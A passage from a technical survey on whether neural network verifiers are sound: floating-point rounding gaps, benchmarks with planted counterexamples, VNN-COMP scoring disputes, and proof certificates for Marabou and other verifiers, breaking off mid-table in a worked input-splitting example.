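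Repeating a formal check requires some upkeep. After Flyspeck ended, Harrison changed HOL Light's analysis library, and the project's scripts had to be updated to match. Someone also has to audit the proof, but Adams wrote in 2016 that mathematicians had no accepted process for doing so and showed little concern about it. His own audit covered only the main text of Flyspeck, and he does not count it as independent because he had worked on the project.

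## Tests of whether network verifiers are sound

Anyone who doubts a theorem proved in Lean can rerun the kernel on the proof. Most network verifiers, by contrast, return "verified", "violated" or "unknown", and a "verified" result comes with nothing a user can check. Researchers have therefore tested verifiers on queries with known answers and compared the results of different verifiers.

### Three ways a "verified" answer can be wrong

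A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ a computer can represent only even whole numbers, and it rounds 2⁵³ + 1 back to 2⁵³. Suppose that a network's output for some input is the sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, whose true value is 1. A verifier can go wrong in three ways:

- It can make rounding errors of its own. If it adds from left to right and rounds to the nearest number, it gets 0 and accepts the false claim that the output is below 0.5. Outward rounding gives the enclosure [0, 2], which does not support the claim.
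- It can prove a fact about real numbers that fails on the machine that runs the network. In exact arithmetic the output is 1 and therefore above 0.5, but a machine that adds from left to right returns 0.
- It can have an ordinary bug, such as reading a plus sign as a minus sign, and so bound a different formula.

Rounding and bugs were also problems for the Kepler and Lorenz proofs. But their theorems are only about real numbers, so nothing in them corresponds to the machine that runs the network.

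Some verifiers pass part of their work to a general optimisation solver. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the solver's heuristics can break soundness. They tested verifiers on networks that Zombori and colleagues had built in 2021 to exploit this weakness, and the networks misled three verifiers that use optimisation: MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly.

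### Why a correct enclosure can miss the machine's output

Adding the same three numbers in the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1 in double precision. The result also depends on the precision. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

A verifier that evaluates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right in interval arithmetic never rounds, so its enclosure is [1, 1]. This is correct for the real-valued network, but it does not contain the 0 that a machine gets if it adds 1 before subtracting 2⁵³. Higher precision in the verifier would not help, because exact arithmetic also gives 1.

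Szász and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding encloses the machine's result if it uses the same order and number format as the machine. But if the machine may add in any order, the verifier's enclosure misses a possible result for some sums. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always produce the lowest possible result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that does is computationally intractable in general. More advanced methods, such as CROWN, carry linear formulas through the network instead of intervals. For a sum of constants, these methods reduce to interval arithmetic, so they can also miss a possible result.

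In practice, users often do not know the order in which arithmetic operations run. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPU software rearranges long sums and merges operations for speed, and that parallel threads do not always run in the same order. Even a single GPU can return slightly different outputs when it runs the same network twice on the same input.

Szász and colleagues built networks to exploit such differences, and each of the eight verifiers they tested, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, certified some that were unsafe in deployment. The verifiers were working as designed, so developers cannot fix this as they would a bug. The researchers offer no sound replacement. They suggest that one would need strong assumptions about the machine, ideally that it always adds numbers in the same known order, which the verifier could then copy. They also mention fixed-point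 arithmetic, whose rounding error can be bounded.

### Bounds that allow for floating-point execution

Another approach is to bound the rounding error for every order of addition at once. By a standard result, adding n numbers with rounding to nearest at each step gives a result within about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values from the true sum. In double precision, u is 2⁻⁵³. For 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³, this bound is about 2 × 2⁻⁵³ × 2⁵⁴ = 4. Widening the true value by 4 on each side gives [−3, 5], which contains both 0 and 1 but is much wider than necessary.

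In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) adds rounding bounds to a fast test of local robustness. The test uses a bound L on how quickly the gap between the scores of the top class and any other class can shrink as the input changes. If the gap is 2 and L is 5, changing the input by a distance of up to 0.3 can shrink the gap by at most 1.5, so the network's answer cannot change.

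Tobler and colleagues had already written a formally verified program that does this test in exact fractions. Exact fractions prevent rounding errors in the program but not in the network. For each of three image classifiers, Murray collected 30 pairs of inputs that refute the program's certificates when the network runs in single precision. The two inputs in a pair were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart, far too close to matter in practice. At the distances normally used for these classifiers, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

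The certificates held up at these distances because the rounding errors were tiny and most images passed the test by a wide margin. The program never checks that the errors are small. Murray shows that someone who controls a network's weights can make the program issue false certificates for ordinary test images at the usual distances.

The new method keeps L and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs for every input within the given distance. In the example, if rounding can change the gap by at most 0.1, a computed gap of 2 means a true gap of at least 1.9. Elsewhere in the region the true gap is at least 0.4, so the machine computes at least 0.3, and the certificate holds. If rounding could change the gap by 0.3, the same calculation would give −0.1, and the method would not certify the input. The method must also rule out overflow, which occurs when a number becomes too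 large for the format.

With these bounds, Murray lost few certificates on four of the five image classifiers and on a classifier of tabular data. Murray lost more on the fifth image classifier, which was for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Measuring that network's behaviour in double precision before deployment recovered most of the certificates lost there. The method takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor.

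Other ways of handling rounding were slower or certified less. Computing L in exact fractions is too slow for large networks, so Murray computes it in double precision and tracks the rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster. GPUPoly, an earlier verifier that also accounts for floating-point execution, certified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers in single precision because of its allowances for rounding.

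The new method applies to fully connected networks whose activation functions need no rounding, such as ReLU, and assumes that the machine rounds to nearest under the IEEE standard. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, taking some standard facts about matrices as axioms. The experiments used a separate, unverified Python implementation, so a bug in it could still produce a false certificate.

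For large networks, worst-case rounding bounds may be too loose to prove much. Yao and colleagues compared such bounds, one operation at a time, with the rounding differences they measured on four kinds of GPU. For transformers, the bounds were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the measured differences. Yao and colleagues use the measured differences to detect providers that secretly run a different model. A proof cannot rely on such measurements, because a new input or GPU might produce a larger difference.

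### Planted counterexamples

Finding bugs requires queries with known answers, but most benchmarks lack known answers for their hard ones. In 2023, the verifier Marabou returned "verified" for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, which classify images. No other tool in that year's competition found a counterexample to contradict these results. They later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites this case as a reason for building a benchmark with planted counterexamples.

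Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks on random data. For each network they chose ten regions and, in each region, one input that the network should misclassify. Training had conflicting aims, to get these inputs wrong and everything around them right. The second aim makes the counterexamples harder to find, which matters because verifiers usually begin with a quick search for them. If this search succeeds, the verifier never computes the bounds that the benchmark is supposed to test. Zhou and colleagues then attacked the networks with much stronger searches and kept only the 206 of 260 counterexamples that these searches missed. They also added regions without planted counterexamples, so that a developer cannot pass by making a verifier reject everything.

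A "verified" answer for any of the 206 regions is certainly false. Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per query, and their percentages for the individual networks add up to these totals:

| Verifier | Version or setting | False "verified" answers | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | activation splitting | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN | input splitting | 7 of 206 | average pooling |
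| NeuralSAT | activation splitting | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | input splitting | 4 of 206 | average pooling |
| Marabou | 2023 version | 29 of 206 | tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou | 2024 version | 0 of 186 | none |
| PyRAT | default | 0 of 186 | none |

The last two verifiers did not support vision transformers, so they faced 20 fewer regions.

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from one bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both verifiers use to compute bounds. The bug affected average-pooling layers, which slide a window across their input and output the average of the numbers inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. With six numbers in a row and a window of three, this gives two averages, whereas moving the window one place at a time gives four. When a network broke the assumption, the library computed wrong bounds without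 warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix.

Comparing these two verifiers could easily have missed the bug, because both used the faulty library. Comparing the interval programs for the Kepler conjecture could likewise have missed an error in any formula they shared.

Marabou's developers suspected that its false answers came from its connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, but nobody has established the cause. The 2024 version gave no false answers on the tanh networks but could not run on the vision transformers, so the benchmark does not show whether the underlying problem is gone.

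### Disagreements in the annual competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers usually do not know the correct answers, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. If it does, the tool that answered "verified" loses points. If no tool finds a counterexample, the "verified" answer counts as correct.

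In 2025 this rule ran into the problem of floating-point execution. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware. An input might violate the condition on the machine where a verifier found it but not on the machine that scored the answer. They therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted a counterexample if it missed violating the condition by no more than a millionth. The number of incorrect results depended heavily on this choice:

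| Verifier | No tolerance | Tolerance of a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The tolerance turned 433 "verified" answers from correct to incorrect. Most of them came from SobolBox, which estimates the range of outputs by sampling and optimisation. Its developer says the tool's "verified" answers are not sound. The competition's other two tools, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, had no incorrect results under either rule.

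Allowing a tolerance can also lead to a correct answer being penalised. Suppose a network's output is claimed to be always positive, and its true minimum is 0.00003. One verifier proves the claim, but another submits an input where the output is 0.00003, which counts as a violation under a tolerance of 0.0001. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new rule for such cases. The input must lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input gets full points, but tools that answered "verified" lose no points.

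Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. The rule protects correct proofs, but it can also protect a false "verified" answer if rounding in the organisers' run hides a real violation. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run uses floating-point arithmetic and may differ from the real-valued network.

The main track in 2026 had 3,373 queries and thirteen tools. Eight of the tools had incorrect results:

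| Verifier | Incorrect results | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These totals combine false "verified" answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they overstate the number of unsound proofs. Agate's developer blames its poor result partly on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, and has since fixed the bug. The penalties can outweigh many correct answers. On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT answered 963 of 1,080 queries correctly and 86 incorrectly, and scored −3,270 points.

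Two of the benchmarks, SAT ReLU and a new version of SoundnessBench, test soundness directly. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas into networks. Of these formulas, 50 were known in advance to have a solution, which corresponds to a counterexample, and the other 50 to have none. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, answered all 100 correctly.

### What a passed test leaves open

These tests can easily miss a rare error, as could the referees' spot checks of the Kepler inequalities. They can also miss a bug that affects only particular layers or settings. For example, SoundnessBench would not have exposed the bug in auto_LiRPA if all its average-pooling networks had moved their windows by exactly the window's width.

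A verifier can also pass the benchmark by not answering, so one that always timed out would have a perfect record. In one of the average-pooling networks, the strong searches missed all ten planted counterexamples, yet neither α,β-CROWN nor NeuralSAT gave a false "verified" answer, even though both used the faulty library there too.

Planted counterexamples may also become less useful as searches improve. The verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested found few of them, but on the 2026 version of the benchmark, α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of the 60 queries. Finding a counterexample shows that the search works, but it gives little evidence about whether the bounds are sound, because the verifier may never have had to compute them.

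The situation that misled people about Marabou in 2023 could arise again. The 2026 competition included a vision-transformer benchmark whose designers had removed queries with easily found counterexamples. ACT reported all 200 queries as verified and came first on that benchmark, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT's answers counted as correct. They may be correct, but the competition provides no evidence either way for the queries that only ACT verified. Ladner and colleagues include the designers' warning that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

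A newcomer called Vibecheck finished second overall. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It settled 3,108 queries in the main track and gave no incorrect results, which is good evidence that it rarely makes mistakes on queries like these. But a user who wants to know whether a network is safe on one particular region needs a reason to believe that specific answer, and a low average error rate does not provide one. The organisers' long-term goal is to require a proof with every "verified" answer.

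## Proof certificates produced by network verifiers

Some verifiers can already supply such a proof. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proof production to Marabou. They knew of no other network verifier that had it at the time. Later work proved that a checker for these proofs is correct, made the proofs smaller, and developed a different format for other verifiers.

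### Why "no counterexample" needs a proof

A counterexample is its own certificate because anyone can check it by running the network on it, although rounding differences between machines may affect the result. A "verified" answer cannot be checked this way, because it covers infinitely many inputs and running the network on any finite number of them proves nothing about the rest.

A counterexample is short, however long the search for it took, because it is a single list of input values. Nobody knows whether every true "verified" answer has a short proof. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so a method that always gave short proofs that none exists would show that the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal. Whether they are equal is a major open question, and Isac and colleagues note that such a method may be impossible. The proofs described here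 follow the verifier's search, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### A contradiction at one leaf

Once a verifier has decided whether a neuron is active, the neuron's output is a linear function of its input. After enough activation splits, the verifier can therefore rule out a leaf of the search using only linear constraints, which describe the network, the input region and the violation it is looking for. If no values satisfy all of these constraints, the leaf contains no counterexample.

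Suppose the constraints at a leaf include y ≤ x, x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2. With the variables on the left, they become

- y − x ≤ 0
- x ≤ 1
- −y ≤ −2

Multiplying each of the three lines by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no x and y satisfy all three constraints. The multipliers 1, 1, 1 are the certificate. A checker only has to multiply, add, and confirm that no multiplier is negative, since a negative one would reverse an inequality. *Farkas' lemma*, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite list of linear constraints has no solution.

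Solvers usually compute the multipliers in floating-point arithmetic. If the first one comes out as 0.999, the sum is

0.001x − 0.001y ≤ −1.

The variables no longer cancel, and x = −1000 with y = 0 satisfies this inequality. A checker that requires exact cancellation must reject the leaf. But the variables in a verification query normally have known bounds, because the input region is a box. If x is at least −10 and y is at most 10, the remainder 0.001x − 0.001y is at least −0.02, so it cannot be −1 or less, which restores the contradiction. If the bounds were −1000 and 1000, the remainder could be as low as −2 and the check would fail. Rounded multipliers are good enough when the remainder is small compared with the margin of the contradiction.

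Marabou's certificates contain multipliers only for the equations, not for the variable bounds. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results, and uses the bounds to compute the largest value the sum can take. The sum must be 0 for any solution, so a negative largest value is a contradiction. In the example, if the neuron is active, then y = x, and the multiplier 1 for the equation x − y = 0 is enough, since x − y is at most 1 − 2 = −1. Any multipliers, even negative or badly rounded ones, give an equation that holds for every solution, so a bad multiplier can make a check fail but cannot make a false contradiction pass if the checker's arithmetic is correct.

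### The tree above the leaves

Isac and colleagues illustrate the whole certificate with a small network. It has two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and two neurons, one after the other:

- the first neuron receives b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and outputs f₁ = ReLU(b₁)
- the second neuron receives b₂ = −2f₁ and outputs f₂ = ReLU(b₂), which is also the network's output

The query asks whether the output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. It cannot, and a tree with three leaves proves it:

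| Leaf | Contradiction |
|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | b₁ must be at most 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1 |
| First active, second inactive | f₂ must be 0, but the query requires at least 0.25 |
| Both active | b₂ must be at least 0, but it equals −2x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most −2 |

The last leaf has five equations, two of which come from the splits, and its certificate is the list −2, 1, 0, −2, 0. With these multipliers, b₁ and f₁ cancel, which leaves −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. Since b₂ is at least 0, the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2. The second leaf needs no multipliers, and its certificate only identifies f₂ as the variable whose bounds conflict.

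The checker walks through the tree from the root. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the active and inactive cases of one neuron in the query, so they cover every possibility, and updates the bounds and equations for each branch. At each leaf, it computes the combination and tests whether its largest value is negative. It does not have to run a linear solver or choose which neuron to split.

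In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues describe a later encoding that adds a variable for the difference between a neuron's output and its input. This difference is never negative and is 0 when the neuron is active. A split then changes bounds without adding equations, so every list of multipliers in the tree has the same length.

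### Why lemmas make proofs larger

Verifiers try to avoid splits by tightening the bounds on the variables. In the small network, f₁ is never negative, so b₂ = −2f₁ is at most 0. The second neuron is therefore inactive and f₂ is 0, which contradicts the required 0.25. This proves the result without a split.

The step from f₁ to b₂ uses an equation, so a list of multipliers can justify it. The step from b₂ to f₂ uses the ReLU function, which is not linear, so no combination of the equations can justify it. Marabou records this kind of step as a *lemma*, which contains the new bound, the name of the rule that produced it, and multipliers that prove the bound to which the rule was applied. In another example, from Isac and colleagues, an upper bound of 5 on a neuron's output lowers the upper bound on its input from 7 to 5.

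A single run can tighten bounds many thousands of times. For tightenings that use only equations, Marabou keeps one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and one for its upper bound, instead of storing every step. When a bound improves, Marabou combines the old lists into a new one that derives the bound directly from the original equations and bounds. The storage therefore depends on the number of variables and equations, not on the number of steps.

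Lemmas cannot be merged in this way, because multipliers only combine equations. Each lemma stays in the proof with its own list of multipliers, and later steps can rely on its bound. The checker also needs code for every rule, and it must ensure that a lemma is used only at the node where Marabou learned it or at that node's descendants. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists eight rules for ReLU alone, and other activation functions need their own rules.

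### The first proofs for collision-avoidance networks

Isac and colleagues tested their version of Marabou on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They checked four properties of each network, for a total of 180 queries, and Marabou found no counterexample for 113.

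The proofs for these 113 queries had more than 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 each. The checker rejected 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. A proof is complete only if every leaf passes, so 16 of the 113 proofs were incomplete. Most of the 16 had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many, which Isac and colleagues suspect was due to numerical problems in the query itself.

The general logic solver cvc5, whose arithmetic is more reliable than a typical network verifier's, confirmed that all 77 rejected leaves were contradictory, taking less than 20 seconds for each. Marabou's answers had therefore been right, and only the multipliers were wrong. Solvers like cvc5 are far too slow for whole networks, but Marabou had already reduced the problem to small pieces. If such a solver also produces a proof, that proof can replace the rejected leaf in the tree.

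Producing the proofs added 5.7 per cent to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original search. However, Isac and colleagues had switched off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, so this figure probably excludes the slowdown from running without them. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that proof production was still compatible with only some of the verifier's features.

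The checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic. Isac and colleagues proposed trusting it because it was far simpler than the verifier and never divided, which made its arithmetic more stable. It could still accept a false leaf, because rounding can make a positive largest value appear negative. Nobody had proved that the checker's rounding errors were always smaller than the margins.

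### A checker proved correct in Imandra

Imandra is an industrial proof assistant for writing programs, proving theorems about them and running them. Its language is a subset of OCaml and supports exact arithmetic. Komendantskaya explains in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) that the researchers chose Imandra because the C++ checker had no correctness proof and relied on floating-point arithmetic. The theorems describe the same program that runs, so nobody has to compare two versions by hand.

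Developing a certified proof checker took several years. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a checker with several modes that traded reliability for speed, and its correctness proof had only begun. The 2024 version had a correctness proof for only its core. It was also very slow, taking 106 seconds on 90 robot navigation queries, compared with 0.05 seconds for the C++ checker.

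The version of the checker that Desmartin and colleagues presented in 2025 comes with a proof that if it accepts a tree, the query at the root has no solution. If the check at a leaf succeeds, the weighted sum of the constraints is negative for all values of the variables. But at a solution the sum could not be negative, because each equation contributes 0 and each inequality, written as "expression ≥ 0", contributes a non-negative amount. The leaf therefore has no solution.

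This is the half of Farkas' lemma that makes certificates trustworthy. The checker does not need the other half, that a contradictory leaf always has suitable multipliers, because a missing certificate can only cause a rejection. Existing formal proofs of the lemma rely on a large library of matrix theory in another proof assistant. Desmartin and colleagues avoided this by treating the constraints as a list of linear formulas, and then proved that the list is equivalent to Marabou's matrix of equations and its bounds.

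On two benchmarks, the Imandra checker took on average about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as Marabou took to solve the queries and check the proofs in C++. Using Imandra removes the C++ code and its rounding from the trusted base, which is worth the extra time for a single important result, but checking would take up most of the running time for thousands of queries.

The correctness proof covers leaves and splits, including splits on the value of a single variable, in which one branch has x ≤ c and the other has x ≥ c. If x is a network input, this is input splitting. The Imandra checker does not yet check bound-tightening lemmas; *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) still lists this as a planned extension. Marabou therefore has to either do without lemmas, which can mean many more splits, or rely on the C++ program to check them.

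### Removing lemmas that a proof does not need

Marabou stores each lemma immediately, before it is known whether the proof will use it. The paper on proof minimisation illustrates the waste with a network whose output is f₂ + 2f₃, where f₂ and f₃ are outputs of ReLU neurons. The query is whether the output can be −1 or less, which is impossible because f₂ and f₃ are never negative.

In the example, Marabou first derives two lemmas, which together show that both neurons are inactive. It then finds multipliers that give a sum with a largest value of −2. This calculation uses the lemma about the input of the neuron with output f₃ but not the lemma about f₂, so the program can delete the lemma about f₂. It then tests whether the other lemma is needed. Replacing the derived upper bound of 0 on that neuron's input with the original bound of 1 raises the largest value from −2 to −1, which is still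 negative, so this lemma can also be deleted.

The program applies both steps at every leaf as soon as Marabou has closed it. It traces which lemmas the leaf uses and which earlier lemmas those depend on. It then drops lemmas, starting with those that have the smallest effect, as long as the slack allows. Suppose a proof has a slack of 1 and uses two lemmas that contribute 0.5 and 0.6. The program can drop only one. If another part of the proof depends on the 0.5 lemma, dropping the 0.6 lemma is better, so the program doesn't consider dropping lemmas that it has to keep for other reasons.

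As printed, the procedure also drops a lemma when removing it makes a leaf's largest value exactly 0, which is not a contradiction. The checker would reject that leaf, so the error could turn a valid proof into one that fails the check, but it could not get a false proof accepted.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues compared proofs before and after minimisation on six benchmarks. The table gives averages per query, and the size of a proof is the number of lists of multipliers in it:

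| Benchmark | Hidden neurons | Proof size | Verification (s) | Checking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66 → 7.8 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 65–198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 | 13.8 → 2.6 |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
| MaxLeaky (types of wine) | 112 | 55,343 → 34,853 | 60.9 → 59.7 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
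| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

Most of the reduction came from tracing which lemmas the proof uses, and less came from dropping lemmas that it uses but does not need. On the digit classifier, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them, so a certificate does not always make checking fast.

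The original proofs also used a lot of memory. An ACAS Xu query has roughly 600 equations, so 302,021 full lists of multipliers would hold about 180 million numbers and take up almost 1.5 gigabytes in double precision. Many of the lists are mostly zeros, but some queries produce far more lists than average. With a limit of 16 gigabytes, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries ran out of memory. Tracing alone eliminated these failures and raised the number of solved queries from 123 to 151, while the other 29 ran out of time. On safeNLP, with a limit of 2 gigabytes, 272 of 1,080 queries ran out of memory before minimisation, and 208 still did after it.

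One ACAS Xu query failed the check or ran out of memory with every method. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues link this to the problems in the 2022 experiment and suspect Marabou is numerically unstable on this query. All these measurements used Marabou's own floating-point checker. The researchers included every benchmark from the annual competition on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scaled reasonably well, and the largest network among them has fewer than 2,000 neurons.

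### Proofs for bound-propagation verifiers

The fastest verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, do not solve a linear program at every leaf. They carry bounds through the network layer by layer, often on a graphics processor, so they have no multipliers to put in a certificate. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer note that these verifiers still split on activations as Marabou does, and introduce a format called APTP that stores only the tree, without the reason each leaf is closed.

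Duong and colleagues give an example in which the network has four hidden neurons and the tree has four leaves. The proof file declares the inputs, outputs and neurons, gives the input region and the violation, and then describes each leaf in about a line. One leaf's only condition is that the input of neuron 4 is negative. Another leaf requires the input of neuron 4 to be at least 0 and that of neuron 2 to be negative. The weights stay in the network's own file. Duong and colleagues added this output to two existing verifiers, which takes little extra work because the verifiers make these branching decisions anyway.

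The checker has to derive the contradiction at each leaf. It first confirms that the tree is complete, then turns each leaf into an optimisation problem and passes it to Gurobi. A leaf may leave many neurons undecided. For example, the leaf that fixes only neuron 4 covers eight combinations of the other three. The checker adds a variable that is 0 or 1 for each undecided neuron, and Gurobi may have to search through the combinations, which is part of the work that a certificate normally lets the checker avoid.

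These problems also require bounds on the input of every undecided neuron. Suppose a neuron's input z ranges from −1 to 3. The encoding requires an active neuron's output to equal z and be at most 3. If a bug replaced the 3 with a 2, the problem would exclude every network input that makes z greater than 2. Gurobi could then correctly report that the problem has no solution even though the network has a counterexample.

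Duong and colleagues tested the checker on 400 problems with 16 networks, which had up to several thousand neurons and millions of parameters. They report that it clearly outperformed earlier proof checkers and could check proofs from different verifiers. The checker has about 800 lines of Python, compared with about 20,000 for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT.

These 800 lines are only a small part of the trusted base. Duong and colleagues say that their correctness argument assumes the solver is right, and suggest using several solvers as a safeguard. Gurobi, which may have contributed to Marabou's false answers in 2023, computes in floating point. A verifier and a checker that both use it might share a fault.

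Nobody has proved the Python code correct either. Duong and colleagues examined it with CrossHair, a tool that explores the paths through a program up to a certain depth. The printed algorithm shows why a full proof would be useful. It builds one optimisation problem, adds the constraints of each leaf in turn and never removes them. If the code followed this literally, then after two leaves the constraints would require a neuron's input to be both negative and at least 0. No network can satisfy that, so every later leaf would pass. The paper's worked example starts afresh at each leaf, so the program presumably does too.

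Another approach is to extract multipliers from the bound propagation itself. Bound-propagation verifiers replace an undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For example, if the input z is between −1 and 3, the output is at most ¾(z + 1), which is 0 at z = −1 and 3 at z = 3. A certificate can use this inequality like any other, but it holds only if z stays between −1 and 3. The certificate must therefore also prove these bounds, which depend on similar lines in earlier layers. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues name such proofs as future work for Marabou.

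*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a design for certificates of this kind. Each leaf has multipliers that combine its constraints into either a contradiction or the claim that the output is safe. One tree can contain both input and activation splits. All multipliers are fractions, and the checker requires the variables to cancel exactly, so a solver's rounded multipliers must be corrected before the checker accepts them. The paper proves the rules sound but reports no experiments, so the size and checking time of such proofs for a real network are unknown.

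### What the checker receives without proof

Even the Imandra theorem starts from a list of equations and bounds. Marabou simplifies the query before it starts recording a proof, and in the 2022 version the proof did not cover this step. The list also contains bounds on the hidden neurons, which a program computes from the input region. In an example by Desmartin and colleagues, a neuron receives 2x₁ + x₂ with both inputs between 0 and 1, so its input lies between 0 and 3. If a bug gave 2 as the upper bound, a correct checker could accept a proof that does not cover inputs for which the sum exceeds 2. Recomputing these bounds inside the checker would take only one pass through the network.

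Another program has to read the network and the query from their files. Most verifiers use the ONNX format for networks and VNN-LIB for queries. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025) point out that neither format has a formally defined meaning. The ONNX documentation describes its convolution operation in a single sentence, and for several other operations it refers readers to software such as PyTorch. If a verifier misreads how far a pooling window moves, as auto_LiRPA did, its certificate can be a valid proof about a different network. Without a formal definition of the format, nobody can state as a theorem that a program reads it correctly.

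VNN-LIB queries also describe a violation of the property the user wants to prove. To prove that an output is always positive, the user asks whether it can be 0 or less. A user who forgets to negate the condition may receive a valid proof of the wrong statement. The files are hard to check by eye, because a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines. Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let users write the property directly and generate the queries from it. This makes the statement much easier to read, but the program that generates the queries becomes part of the trusted base.

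## A checkable certificate for input splitting

The certificates that verifiers produce today mostly record activation splits. But for networks with few inputs, many verifiers split the input box, as the programs for the Kepler inequalities did. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) describes such a procedure, which returns only true or false and discards its tree of boxes. Solovyev and Hales's search program instead returns its tree as a certificate.

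A network verifier could do the same. The certificate proposed below is extrapolated from the mathematical proofs. No published tool appears to take a complete input-split tree for a neural network and recompute the bound at every leaf, though existing programs do parts of this check.

### A network with two inputs

Take the small network

f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y)

with x and y both in [0, 1]. The claim is that f is above −0.3 on the whole square. In fact f is never negative. The first term is always x + y. If x is at least y, the second term is x − y and f equals 2y. Otherwise the second term is 0 and f equals x + y.

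Interval arithmetic gives a much weaker result. On the whole square, x + y lies in [0, 2] and x − y lies in [−1, 1]. The first ReLU is therefore at least 0 and the second at most 1, so the lower bound on f is −1. This bound combines x = 0 in the first term with x = 1 in the second, which is the dependency problem again. Cutting the range of x reduces the mismatch. With two halves the bound is −0.5, and with four quarters it is good enough:

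| Range of x (y in [0, 1]) | x + y | x − y | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1/4] | [0, 1.25] | [−1, 0.25] | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| [1/4, 1/2] | [0.25, 1.5] | [−0.75, 0.5] | 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 |
| [1/2, 3/4] | [0.5, 1.75] | [−0.5, 0.75] | 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 |
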